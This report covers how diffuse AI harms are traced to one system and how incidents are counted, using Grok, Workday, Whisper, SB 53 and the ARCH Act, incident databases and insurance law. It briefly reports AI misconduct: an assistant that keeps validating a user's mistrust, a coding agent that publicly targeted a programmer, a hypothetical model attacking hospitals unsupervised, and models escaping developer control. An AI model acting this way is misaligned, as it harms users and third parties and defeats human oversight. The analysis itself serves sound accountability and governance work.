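# Tracing diffuse and aggregated harms to a single AI system

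## What it means to trace a spread-out harm to one AI system

In the study of AI harms, attribution means showing that a particular AI system contributed to a harm and that some person or company should answer for it. This is fairly easy after a single accident, such as a driverless car hitting a pedestrian, because investigators have a time, a place and a car to examine. Much of the harm that people connect with AI is diffuse, meaning that it is spread so thinly over people or time that each case looks minor or unrelated to the others. Only the aggregated harm, the total across all the cases, looks serious. Lu (2025) argues in *Regulating Algorithmic Harms* that such harms can grow partly because they are small, since victims do not know of them, regulators do not know to look, and companies have little incentive to fix them.

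A spread-out harm can come from many small misuses of one model, from one failure that recurs wherever a shared component is used, or from a slow change in a whole population.

Grok, a chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, is a case of many small misuses. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking it to undress the people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before, and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. Each image began with one user's request. In November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued the companies behind Grok.

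Derek Mobley is suing Workday, whose software handles job applications for other companies, alleging that its screening tools discriminate against applicants aged 40 or over. So far, this is only an allegation. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, and about 1.1 billion applications were rejected in the period at issue, according to a Workday figure reported by the law blog Labor and Employment Law Insights. If a shared component did score older applicants lower, the same error would recur across many employers, a pattern known as correlated failure.

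A slow effect is harder to illustrate because there is no single episode to describe. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules. Over many sessions, the assistant keeps endorsing the same explanation, and the user finds it harder to consider others. If this happened across the users of a popular assistant, a population could become somewhat more suspicious without any single reply seeming worth reporting. Li and colleagues offer this scenario as a hypothesis to test, not an observation. The usual incident records would not settle the question either. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of more than 200 entries in the AI Incident Database, sets aside the effects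 of AI companions on human relationships because they rarely take the form of separate incidents.

### The chain of questions

Anyone who wants to pin one of these harms on one AI system has five things to settle, roughly in this order:

1. Did harm occur, and how much of it?
2. Did an AI system contribute?
3. Which model was it, and in which version?
4. Did that model make the difference, or would the harm have come anyway?
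5. Who must answer for it?

It takes work even to establish that the harm exists. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that criminal and abusive uses of AI-generated content are well documented, but systematic data on their prevalence and severity remain limited. Grok's sexualised images have been counted unusually well, yet the counts still disagree. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to pick out images of women from 525,000 posts and another to classify which images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, drew a random sample of 20,000 images, found that about 65 percent were sexualised, and extrapolated to a total of just over three million. Part of the gap between the two totals arises because the centre also counted images of men and children. Harm from the reassuring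 assistant is even harder to establish, because advice is supposed to change minds, and Li and colleagues insist that an assessor specify the bad outcome before looking for it.

Grok posted the pictures from its own account, so there is little doubt that AI contributed. In the Workday case, whether AI contributed is the main dispute. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), an account of two court filings, Workday argues that for most of the 15,000 or more people who have joined the age claim, there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored them. Workday adds that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair reason not to infer the software's involvement from a rejection letter, but it does little to show that the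 software did no harm, because most job applicants are rejected or hear nothing wherever they apply. The useful comparison would be how often this happened to older applicants, relative to younger ones, with the features on and with them off. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, since the data the parties exchanged contain no ages.

Even when an investigator has identified the model involved, the harm might have happened without it. Tools for faking nude pictures existed before Grok, and a user whom Grok refused might have gone to one of them. The jump from 311,762 images to 4.4 million is limited evidence of Grok's effect because Grok was already producing images in the earlier period. Publicity accounts for some of the rise, since interest took off on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. The fall after X restricted the feature on 8 January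 is better evidence of the product's role, but it doesn't show whether users then turned to other tools.

Lawyers distinguish between **general causation**, which is proof that a thing can cause a kind of harm, and **specific causation**, which is proof that it caused a particular person's harm. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 medical notes typed by doctors contain a serious error, compared with 30 of every 1,000 written by a transcription tool. If the two sets of notes are otherwise alike, the tool adds ten errors per thousand, which is good evidence of general causation. But a patient with a faulty note from the tool cannot tell from these figures whether hers is one of those ten or one of the 20 that would have happened anyway. Over 100,000 notes, the tool would account for about 1,000 errors, but nobody could confidently identify any one of them. Diffuse harms often have this problem,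 where the total is fairly certain but it is unclear which cases belong to it. The later discussion of proving causation covers the tests that courts and scientists use to get from one kind of proof to the other.

Naming a model can answer a question about cause, but it cannot answer the last question, which is about responsibility. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, point out that AI systems are not legal persons, so only people and institutions can be liable. They also distinguish causing something from being liable for it. With some exceptions, such as an employer's liability for its staff, an actor must have been a cause in order to be liable, but many causes carry no liability. A cause also need not be the only one or the most important. In the Grok case, the developer, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, blames "bad actors", as Rankin (2026)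 reports in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*; Virginia's attorney general says the company stripped out standard safeguards to win users. Both sides point to a real cause, since users typed the requests and the company chose the safeguards.

### What "one AI system" can refer to

The question of which model was involved is ambiguous, because in everyday speech people use one name for several things. A **model** is one identifiable version of a trained network. Retraining it produces a new version, even if the name on the screen stays the same. An **AI system** is a product built on one or more models, with its instructions, tools and safeguards. A **deployment** is one use of a model in one product or organisation.

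Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, shows how these can differ. It sometimes writes down sentences that nobody spoke. Fortune (2024) reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a tool from the company Nabla, built on Whisper and fine-tuned (trained further) on medical language. Suppose an invented sentence appears in a patient's record. If the fault is in Whisper, other products built on that version should show it too. If the fine-tuning introduced it, only Nabla's version of the model should have it. The fault might also come from how Nabla's product processes the text afterwards, or from noise in the clinic's rooms, since software developers say the fabrications tend to occur around pauses, background sounds and music. These explanations predict different patterns of cases and point to different companies.

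The company that trains a model is usually called the **developer**, and the company that puts it to use is the **deployer**. In Hoffmann's example, OpenAI builds a customer-service chatbot on its own language model for an insurance company. OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer, and the insurer's customers are the users. One company can hold both roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A firm like Nabla doesn't fit neatly into either role, since it takes someone else's model and trains it further.

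Hoffmann remarks that outsiders generally cannot tell which model underlies a system that has done harm, so they often cannot tell whether someone misused an ordinary model or built one for the purpose. Even insiders can disagree about where one system ends. Workday says that the three challenged features came from two different companies, which trained them on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. The plaintiffs describe a single recommendation system, and in May 2025 the court sided with them for the purposes of an early ruling. The law firm Proskauer notes that the judge was not persuaded by the argument that effects could vary by employer, even for a tool that trains itself on each employer's data. Such a tool may technically be a different model at every employer, but a court can still treat the decision to offer it as one policy.

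Grok illustrates the difference between a model and a system. After X tightened its rules in January, the chatbot's public account largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, but Grok's own app and website continued to make sexual images in private. A finding that "Grok" caused the harm would therefore leave open whether the remedy is to change the model's training or the settings of each product.

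### Many hands and one source

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a related difficulty, the "problem of many hands": so many officials contribute to what a government does that nobody can say which of them is responsible. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to computing in 1996 as one of four barriers to accountability. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) lists the other three as blaming bugs, finding a scapegoat, and owning a system while disclaiming liability for it.

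In the problem of many hands, one harm has many contributors. To divide responsibility among them, an investigator looks for contracts, job descriptions and records of who decided what. Diffuse harm calls for different evidence because one source causes many harms. The investigator has to compare the cases and find what they share in order to link them to that source.

AI tends to produce both difficulties at once. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) describes how a model combines the work of the people who wrote its training data, ranked its outputs and drafted its guiding principles. A flaw in any of this work, such as a skewed instruction to the rankers, reaches every deployment unless a later check catches it. Reliability engineers call this common-mode failure, in which backup parts share the defect of the part they back up. More parties become involved after the base model is trained.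 *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) sets out a typical chain in which one company supplies the data, a second trains the base model, a third fine-tunes it, a fourth deploys it, and a user does harm with it. Proving each party's share is hard even for a single injury.

Tracing a spread-out harm to one AI system involves connecting the individual harms to the system and dividing responsibility among those who contributed. The difficulty of each step varies by case. Millions of pictures were easy to connect to Grok, and the dispute is over how to divide the blame between users and companies. In the Workday litigation, the connection itself is disputed. For slow effects, neither step has been completed, and users' own beliefs and circumstances also contribute by shaping what they ask for and how they take the answer.

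### What the finding is for

How much proof is enough depends on how it will be used. Nguyen and colleagues use the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an actor owes an explanation to a forum, such as a regulator or a court. The forum can question and judge the actor, who may then face consequences. These range from an entry in a database to a large bill.

Reporting requires the least evidence. A signal, meaning a statistical excess of reports that justifies investigation without proving cause, is enough to record a suspected harm and pass the record on. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, records around three million images as one incident, with a summary written by an AI system. Such an entry is adequate for a public register, though it would not be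 sufficient evidence at a trial.

Correcting a system requires somewhat more information, since whoever makes the repair has to know which part to change. But the repair can be made well before the harm is fully counted. X first limited Grok's image-making on 8 January, two weeks before Conger and colleagues published their estimate. If a restriction turns out to be mistaken, users lose some convenience and the company can lift it.

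To obtain a penalty, the authorities must show that a rule was broken and, often, how many times and with what state of mind. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law, and the number of violations is left for trial. A thousand violations would cost the companies $2.5 million and a million would cost $2.5 billion, so the total depends heavily on what counts as one violation. The state's case is based largely on what the companies said about their safeguards, so it may succeed without proof that Grok injured any particular person.

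Compensation usually requires the most evidence, because a court that awards money to a named person requires proof of specific causation for that person. This is the hardest thing to show when harm is diffuse, but lawmakers can require less. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* cites the American fund for vaccine injuries, which makes roughly 60 percent of its awards through settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. The paper recommends similar pooled schemes for AI harms to supplement ordinary liability.

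The standard can also rise during a single lawsuit. In May 2025, Mobley's allegation that Workday applied one policy to everyone was enough for the judge to let him notify other older applicants. *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) calls the standard he had to meet a "low bar". Eighteen months later, Workday is asking for evidence that its software scored each person who joined. The judge will hear that argument on 9 March 2027.

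## Deciding when many events count as one harm

Before anyone can prove that one AI system caused a total harm, someone has to decide which cases to count toward it, and that decision can settle the outcome. Virginia's claim against Grok's makers is for $2,500 per violation, so it grows with every case counted separately. Other rules apply only above a certain number of deaths, so a harm spread over many small events can stay below the threshold, however large the total, if each event is counted separately.

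A hypothetical case shows how much depends on how events are grouped. Over nine months, an AI model attacks the computer networks of 30 hospitals, at a steady pace and without human supervision. Four patients die in each attack, 120 in all. Nobody else is seriously injured, and the property damage is small. Every attack uses the same version of one developer's model, but investigators can't yet tell whether one criminal gang or several started the attacks.

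### The "single incident" in American law

California's SB 53 is a 2025 law on frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legal archive AGORA's copy of the enacted text, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than ...", or to more than $1 billion of property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

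New York and Illinois have adopted almost the same wording, in laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the definitions "virtually identical". The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* specifies "more than fifty people". Some summaries give the number as 100, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that this figure comes from an earlier version. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also specifies 50 people, $1 billion and "a single incident". So does a federal proposal from July 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act*.

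None of the four texts defines "incident" or includes a rule for combining linked events into one. The OECD's definition of an AI incident, which many databases use, covers a "series of events" but doesn't specify what makes events a series. Sidhu and colleagues describe the question of whether a recurring failure is one incident or many as unsolved.

For the hospitals, this gap determines whether the attacks cross the threshold. They are far below it if counted as thirty incidents with four deaths each, and far above it if counted as one incident with 120 deaths. A natural compromise is to count by gang, since each gang presumably had its own plan. Two gangs with 15 attacks each would both cross the threshold, with 60 deaths per gang, but three gangs with ten attacks each would all fall short, with 40. A gang would need at least 13 attacks, with 52 deaths, to cross it.

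The authorities could learn of some of these deaths by another route. The state laws require developers to report any "critical safety incident". This includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, and tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) that causes death or bodily injury. One death is enough in the last two cases, so each of the 30 attacks would be reportable if it had resulted from loss of control of the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. The gap is therefore widest for ordinary misuse, where criminals with normal access to a model use it to attack hospitals and the model does what they ask.

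In these laws, the figure of 50 people describes the size of a risk, and the reportable event is harm that results when the risk materialises. A regulator could therefore also argue that the developer must report the first attack, even if it killed four people, because an attack on a large hospital might well kill more than 50. The wording allows this reading, though a developer would reply that it makes the number 50 nearly meaningless.

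In July 2025 California's bill used a broader phrase, covering harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", with a threshold of more than 100 people, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025). The final law halves the threshold and drops the words "scheme, or course of conduct". A run of attacks by one gang is easily a course of conduct, so the draft would probably have covered the 120 hospital deaths if one gang was behind them. The enacted law may not, despite its lower threshold. A developer's lawyer could point to the deletion as a sign that legislators meant to exclude such runs, but legislators delete words for many reasons, and a court might still treat a tightly organised campaign as one incident.

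### Joining events by developer, by cause or not at all

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. It would make frontier developers liable without proof of fault and extend that liability along the chain of companies that built the model. Its definition of catastrophic harm includes 100 or more deaths, whether they result from one event or from the "cumulative operation" of one developer's models over any twelve months. Substantial injury or illness to 500 people counts on the same basis, as does more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months.

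The 25th hospital attack would bring the total to 100 deaths, after about seven and a half months. The number of gangs wouldn't matter, and the deaths wouldn't need to be similar. If the same developer's medical chatbot had killed people with bad advice, those deaths would count toward the same total. But the rule doesn't combine deaths across developers. If the gangs had used three rival developers' models for ten attacks each, no developer would reach 100.

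European financial regulation groups incidents by cause. An EU law known as DORA requires banks and other financial firms to report major computer incidents. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) counts smaller incidents as one major incident if they have happened at least twice within six months, have "the same apparent root cause" and would together be major. All but the smallest firms must check for such repeats every month. The stated reason is that repeats can indicate significant weaknesses in how a firm manages its risks.

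Suppose a bank with two million customers runs an AI fraud filter on a critical payment service. The filter wrongly freezes 60,000 accounts in February and a different 60,000 in May, and customers complain repeatedly both times. Such an incident is major if it crosses two of the regulation's thresholds. The complaints cross one. The customer threshold is more than 100,000 people or more than 10 percent of the service's users, and neither freeze crosses it alone. Together they affect 120,000 people, so the bank has a major incident to report. EU cybersecurity rules for some firms outside finance use the same test, which appears in Springlex's *Article 4 Recurring incidents* (2024).

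DORA doesn't cover hospitals, and a bank would have to report a successful break-in of this kind even without linking it to others. Still, the linking rule is easy to borrow. At a steady pace, about 20 of the 30 attacks fall within any six months, and they account for 80 deaths, well over 50. The word "apparent" also lets investigators link the attacks based on a provisional view of the cause. But under DORA each firm examines only its own incidents, and each hospital was attacked only once, so none would find a repeat. Someone who could see all 30 attacks, such as the developer or a regulator, would have to look for the links.

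Under the EU's AI Act, grouping matters less for deaths because a single death is enough. A "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health", or to certain other harms. Each hospital attack would qualify, but the definition wouldn't require anyone to count the 30 together. The European Commission (2025) notes in draft guidelines that the Act doesn't define "incident" itself.

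The Act has a separate term, "widespread infringement", for breaches that harm people's collective interests. One form requires "common features, including the same unlawful practice or the same interest being infringed", and the same operator (a company such as a developer or deployer) must commit the breach in at least three member states at once. There is no minimum number of victims. The term would fit a hiring tool that unlawfully screened out older applicants across Europe. It fits the hospital attacks poorly, since the obvious lawbreakers are criminals and the developer may have broken no rule.

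### How insurers link losses

Insurers have argued about linking for much longer, because many policies set a limit for each claim or event, and an excess that the customer pays first. An insurer would like many losses to count as one claim when the limit applies per claim, but as separate claims when the excess does. Courts have therefore had to interpret linking clauses that either side might want to stretch.

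English insurance policies often combine losses that arise from "one event" or from one "originating cause". In *Axa Reinsurance v Field* (1996), the House of Lords explained that an event happens at a particular time and place, whereas a cause can be a continuing state of affairs. An originating-cause clause therefore combines more losses than a one-event clause.

Judges and arbitrators decide whether losses belong to one event by comparing their timing, location and cause, and the intentions of the people responsible. Lawyers call these factors the unities. The test goes back to an arbitration over airliners that hijackers blew up in 1970 at Dawson's Field, a Jordanian airstrip. One group decided to destroy the planes, the explosions happened in one place within minutes, and the arbitrator treated them as a single occurrence. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, arbitrators in a reinsurance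 dispute treated the two planes that hit the World Trade Center as two events, even though one group had planned both. The English High Court upheld that decision in 2013.

If two coordinated attacks less than twenty minutes apart can count as two events, 30 attacks over nine months almost certainly count as 30 events. They might still count as one under an originating-cause clause, for instance if a single flaw in the model's safeguards had made every attack possible.

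In *AIG Europe Limited v Woodman and others* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered a third kind of clause, which treated claims as one if they arose from "similar acts or omissions in a series of related matters or transactions". A firm of solicitors had held investors' money for two holiday resorts, in Turkey and Morocco, and had allegedly released it without adequate security. Both developments collapsed. Colledge's *A welcome decision on aggregation* reports 214 claims totalling more than £10 million. The firm's insurer had to pay at most £3 million per claim, so it wanted them all to count as one.

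Nobody disputed that the solicitors' alleged mistakes were similar, but the parties disagreed about whether the transactions were "related". The Court of Appeal had looked for an "intrinsic" relationship between them, a word the UK Supreme Court found hard to understand. The Supreme Court required only some interconnection, judged objectively on the facts. Investors in the same resort had put money into a common project and shared a trust, so their claims were grouped together. The two resorts had different sites, investors and trusts, so the claims formed two groups, and the insurer could owe at most £6 million.

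The same mistake by the same firm was therefore not enough to join the claims. A model that fails in the same way at 30 hospitals resembles the solicitors repeating their error, so an investigator applying this clause would also need something that connects the attacks to each other, such as one gang's extortion plan. The court observed that without such a requirement, claims could be joined almost without limit. Insurance cases can't settle what SB 53 means, because they interpret contracts that divide money between the parties. But they offer tests that have been applied to difficult facts, which AI law so far lacks.

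### A trial on ten incidents

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, made linking part of a procedure for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. They started with 27 possible considerations and settled on eight criteria, which an assessor takes in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Is the incident in scope, or does it fall under an exclusion such as military use?
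3. Does it call for immediate escalation, as the theft of a dangerous model's weights would?
4. Is it part of a pattern of related incidents?
5. What kind of harm did it do, and how severe was it?
6. Is it spreading across borders?
7. Is any of the harm irreversible?
8. If it was a near miss, does it reveal a risk to others?

The assessor looks for a pattern before measuring severity, and so scores a group of small incidents on their combined harm. Grouped incidents must share a root cause and fall within a defined period. The cause can be technical (such as the same model or dataset), a similar behaviour in different models, or a similar context (such as a common adversary). The hospital attacks would qualify because the gangs used the same model. If the gangs had used models from three developers, similar behaviour could still link the attacks, but the ARCH Act would not link them because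 it counts separately for each developer.

The team tried the procedure on ten documented incidents and on variations with changed details, such as the number of countries affected. Five incidents warranted escalation, two warranted an alert to other countries, and three warranted no international action.

| Incident | Result | Notable detail |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked hackers use Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Targets in several countries |
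| Grok users make sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate | About 6,700 images an hour at the peak |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate | About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts |
| Russian military intelligence funds AI-assisted influence campaigns | Escalate | Four entries in the AI Incident Database |
| The pro-Kremlin Pravda network plants disinformation for AI models to learn | Escalate | Ten chatbots repeated its claims 33 percent of the time |
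| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposes a database | Alert | 1.5 million access tokens exposed |
| A coding agent publicly targets a programmer who rejected its work | Alert | Operator and model unknown |
| Police in India disrupt an alleged ricin plot | No action | AI's role unconfirmed |
| The Israeli military reportedly uses AI to identify targets | No action | Military use, outside the scope |
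| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | No action | AI was a possible means of detection, not a cause |

At least four of the five escalated cases built up from many events, and the psychological harm had no triggering event. This is decent evidence that a rule for single incidents would miss harms governments care about. We can't tell from it how often that would happen, because ten incidents are a small sample and, as Gomez and colleagues acknowledge, other assessors might have judged them differently. The boundaries between incidents were awkward even in this exercise. Entry 968 in the AI Incident Database counts toward two of the ten incidents, the influence campaigns and the Pravda network.

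Gomez and colleagues then compared their criteria with SB 53 and the EU rules, and identified four design patterns that lead authorities to miss incidents. The first is waiting for confirmed harm, which can fail when a developer knows that someone has stolen a model but can't see what the thief does with it. The second is assessing every incident individually, which would leave the hospital deaths in separate groups of four. The third is using legal categories that nobody can test quickly, such as an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The fourth is looking for discrete events, which misses standing conditions, meaning continuing low-level harms with no clear start or end. Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring these against an agreed tolerance.

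Better rules would help only if someone had the data to apply them. Developers usually see the early signs, but they have the least incentive to report them, and one developer can't see a pattern that runs across several companies. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado, 2026) calls for shared definitions and data-sharing agreements between companies. Even these measures would not have exposed the Russian campaigns, which left no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors found those campaigns.

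### How broadly to link

A broad rule counts harm that builds up over many events. Thirty attacks that kill 120 patients in total do as much harm as one attack that kills 120. Repetition can also be better evidence of a fault than a single disaster, which might be bad luck. A narrow rule gives a developer little reason to act on the fifth or tenth attack.

A very broad rule can penalise a company for having many users. A model with 500 million users that caused one death a year for every five million of them would cause 100 deaths a year, enough to meet the ARCH Act's threshold. A rival with two million users and 20 deaths a year would be fifty times as dangerous per user, yet stay well under the threshold. A supporter of the bill could answer that developers should pay for the deaths they cause whatever the rate, as the law already requires for some hazardous activities. That is a good answer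 if the aim is to compensate families, but a poor one if the aim is to find out which model is unsafe.

Narrow rules also give developers more certainty about when their duty to report begins, because 60 deaths in one attack are much easier to recognise than a pattern across 30 hospitals. People who compile databases have a different reason to be cautious about grouping events. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, keeps doubtful records apart because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident". But records can be linked without being merged, for example by giving thirty separate records a common label.

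Companies will not always prefer the narrow reading, either. In New York, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and failing to report a critical safety incident is a violation. Suppose the hospital attacks involved a loss of control, so that each was reportable, and the developer reported none. The maximum penalty would be $88 million if the failures to report counted as 30 violations, but $1 million if they counted as one. A developer that had argued for 30 separate incidents to stay below 50 deaths would then have a financial reason to argue that they were a single incident.

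It is probably best to group events differently for different purposes. DORA's test is a good model for reporting, if someone applies it across organisations, because a mistaken link does little harm and investigators can undo it. Before ordering a company to pay based on the combined total, a court should require firmer proof of the link than a shared developer, such as evidence that the same model version failed in the same way.

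Legislators would have to write such a distinction into the law, and they may not do so soon. California's annual review of the definitions in SB 53, due from January 2027, covers "frontier model" and the two kinds of frontier developer, but not "catastrophic risk". Starting in 2028, New York's regulator must recommend any changes it thinks the RAISE Act needs.

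## Collecting incident reports and merging those that belong together

Most public knowledge of AI harms comes from the press, and two large collections turn press coverage into records. The AI Incident Database is a non-profit project whose human editors review articles that volunteers send in. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to sort the world's news.

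In mid-2026, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The OECD monitor also had 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to harm. By mid-November, the AI Incident Database had assigned incident numbers as high as 1828, and the OECD monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards. The two probably draw on much of the same news, so a good part of the gap comes from their rules.

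### What each database counts as one incident

Editors at the AI Incident Database distinguish reports from incidents. A report is a source document, such as an article or a court filing. An incident is the editors' short account of one event, with all the reports about it attached. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, actual or narrowly avoided harm, and at least one adequate source. Editors also ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A later lawsuit or official inquiry into the same event doesn't create a new incident.

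Repeated failures need a different rule. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, worried that researching every repetition would overwhelm editors. In their example, a facial recognition system at Israeli checkpoints misidentifies many Palestinians. The first misidentification would be an incident, and each later one would be a **variant**, a separate event involving the same system, similar causes and similar harms. Each variant has the incident's number plus a suffix, so a hundred misidentifications could count as one incident while each kept its own reference.

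All three conditions normally have to hold. If nobody knows which system was involved in one of two events, Atherton and McGregor usually prefer to mark them as "related", a label that doesn't imply a shared cause. Editors therefore need some evidence about the system to record a second event as a repeat of the first.

The OECD's process is mostly automatic. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and clusters those about the same event. A small language model discards clusters that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events. The models then label the individual articles, and each cluster takes the most common label among its articles. The software finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are most similar to the new one, and a language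 model decides whether any of them belong together.

The software collects articles for only four days after an event. The OECD warns that the software is likely to treat articles published after that as a separate event, and lawsuits and investigations often come months later. The comparison with existing entries should catch some of these duplicates, but Mengesha and colleagues still found many.

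Suppose a transcription tool adds false allergies to patients' records at 40 clinics. A newspaper reveals this in March, a regulator opens an inquiry in April, and a patient sues in June. The AI Incident Database would probably list one incident with three reports, while the OECD might list three incidents. If each clinic's case were documented separately but all the coverage appeared on one day, the OECD might list one incident, and the AI Incident Database might list one incident with 39 variants.

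The OECD's monitor also collects stories that don't describe a particular event. Its entries for 10 November 2026 include a forecast that AI could eliminate 800,000 German jobs over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components. The monitor labels both as hazards. Atherton and McGregor's guide would normally exclude the forecast.

Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged American users to harm themselves, or failed to discourage them. For 2025, the search returned 77 matches from the OECD's monitor, but only three individual cases remained after the team removed duplicates and general stories. The AI Incident Database had 12 matches. Two of these covered large groups of conversations or chatbots, which raised the estimated number of harmful conversations to between 10,014 and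 110,025.

### Four problems for editors

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the database when it held about 750 incidents and described four recurring difficulties.

The first difficulty is unclear timing. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many families fell into serious financial trouble, and the state took many children into foster care. It is unclear when officials introduced the faulty parts of the algorithm, and the harm to a separated family has no obvious end date.

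The database covers all of this in a single entry, Incident 101. In a simple count, it counts the same as Incident 1825, in which a self-driving bus in Toyooka, Japan, hit a stone wall and injured nobody. Separate entries for each family would show the scale better, but they would require details that press reports rarely contain, and they could obscure the accusations' common source. Paeth and colleagues do not resolve this trade-off. Under Atherton and McGregor's newer guide, editors date such an entry by the earliest documented harm, such as the first known discriminatory decision.

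The second problem is multiplicity. A popular system can fail many people in nearly the same way, and reports often lack the details needed to tell the cases apart. Paeth and colleagues mention an American investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that grouped more than a dozen fatal accidents. Chatbots make the problem worse because they have so many users. If a chatbot with 100 million users seriously misled one in every 100,000, it would mislead 1,000 people, and few of those cases would make the news.

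Under the 2026 guide, editors may record a campaign as one incident and give an important event within it its own entry, but they should not create an entry for every post or victim. Incident 1824, for instance, covers a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. The rule is sensible for a public archive, but anyone who needs the number of victims has to read the entries.

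A third difficulty is aggregate harm, which may be visible only across a population. Paeth and colleagues cite a study of YouTube, which allegedly recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the election. It isn't clear that any one viewer was harmed, although the effect on public debate could be serious. In 2024 the database recorded such cases as incidents. Atherton and McGregor now tell editors to classify a study that reports a pattern without identifiable events as an "issue", the database's term for a potential or undetected harm. This makes the incident list more consistent, but the most diffuse harms are now less likely to appear in it, however strong the statistical evidence.

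The last problem is missing facts. Some are private, such as which model a company used. Others are lost because nobody kept the records or someone destroyed them. Sometimes even the company involved cannot know whether the harm would have happened without the AI. One classification scheme that researchers apply to the database deals with this by marking each claimed technical cause as "known" or "potential".

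Editors can also leave out details that the evidence doesn't establish. In Incident 1828, a testing firm's AI agents tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. The firm said the agents were publicly available frontier models, but Epoch AI didn't name the models because it hadn't verified which they were.

The database has more than doubled in size since 2024, and its growth depends partly on what editors choose to work on. Atherton (2026) reports that editors added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, including a cluster from Kosovo and some from older reporting. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to classify the database's incidents by risk and severity, because the volume is becoming impractical for human reviewers.

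### Reports that companies must file

Several laws now require developers, who know things that journalists don't, to report incidents. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model, but the law doesn't require it to include the model's version.

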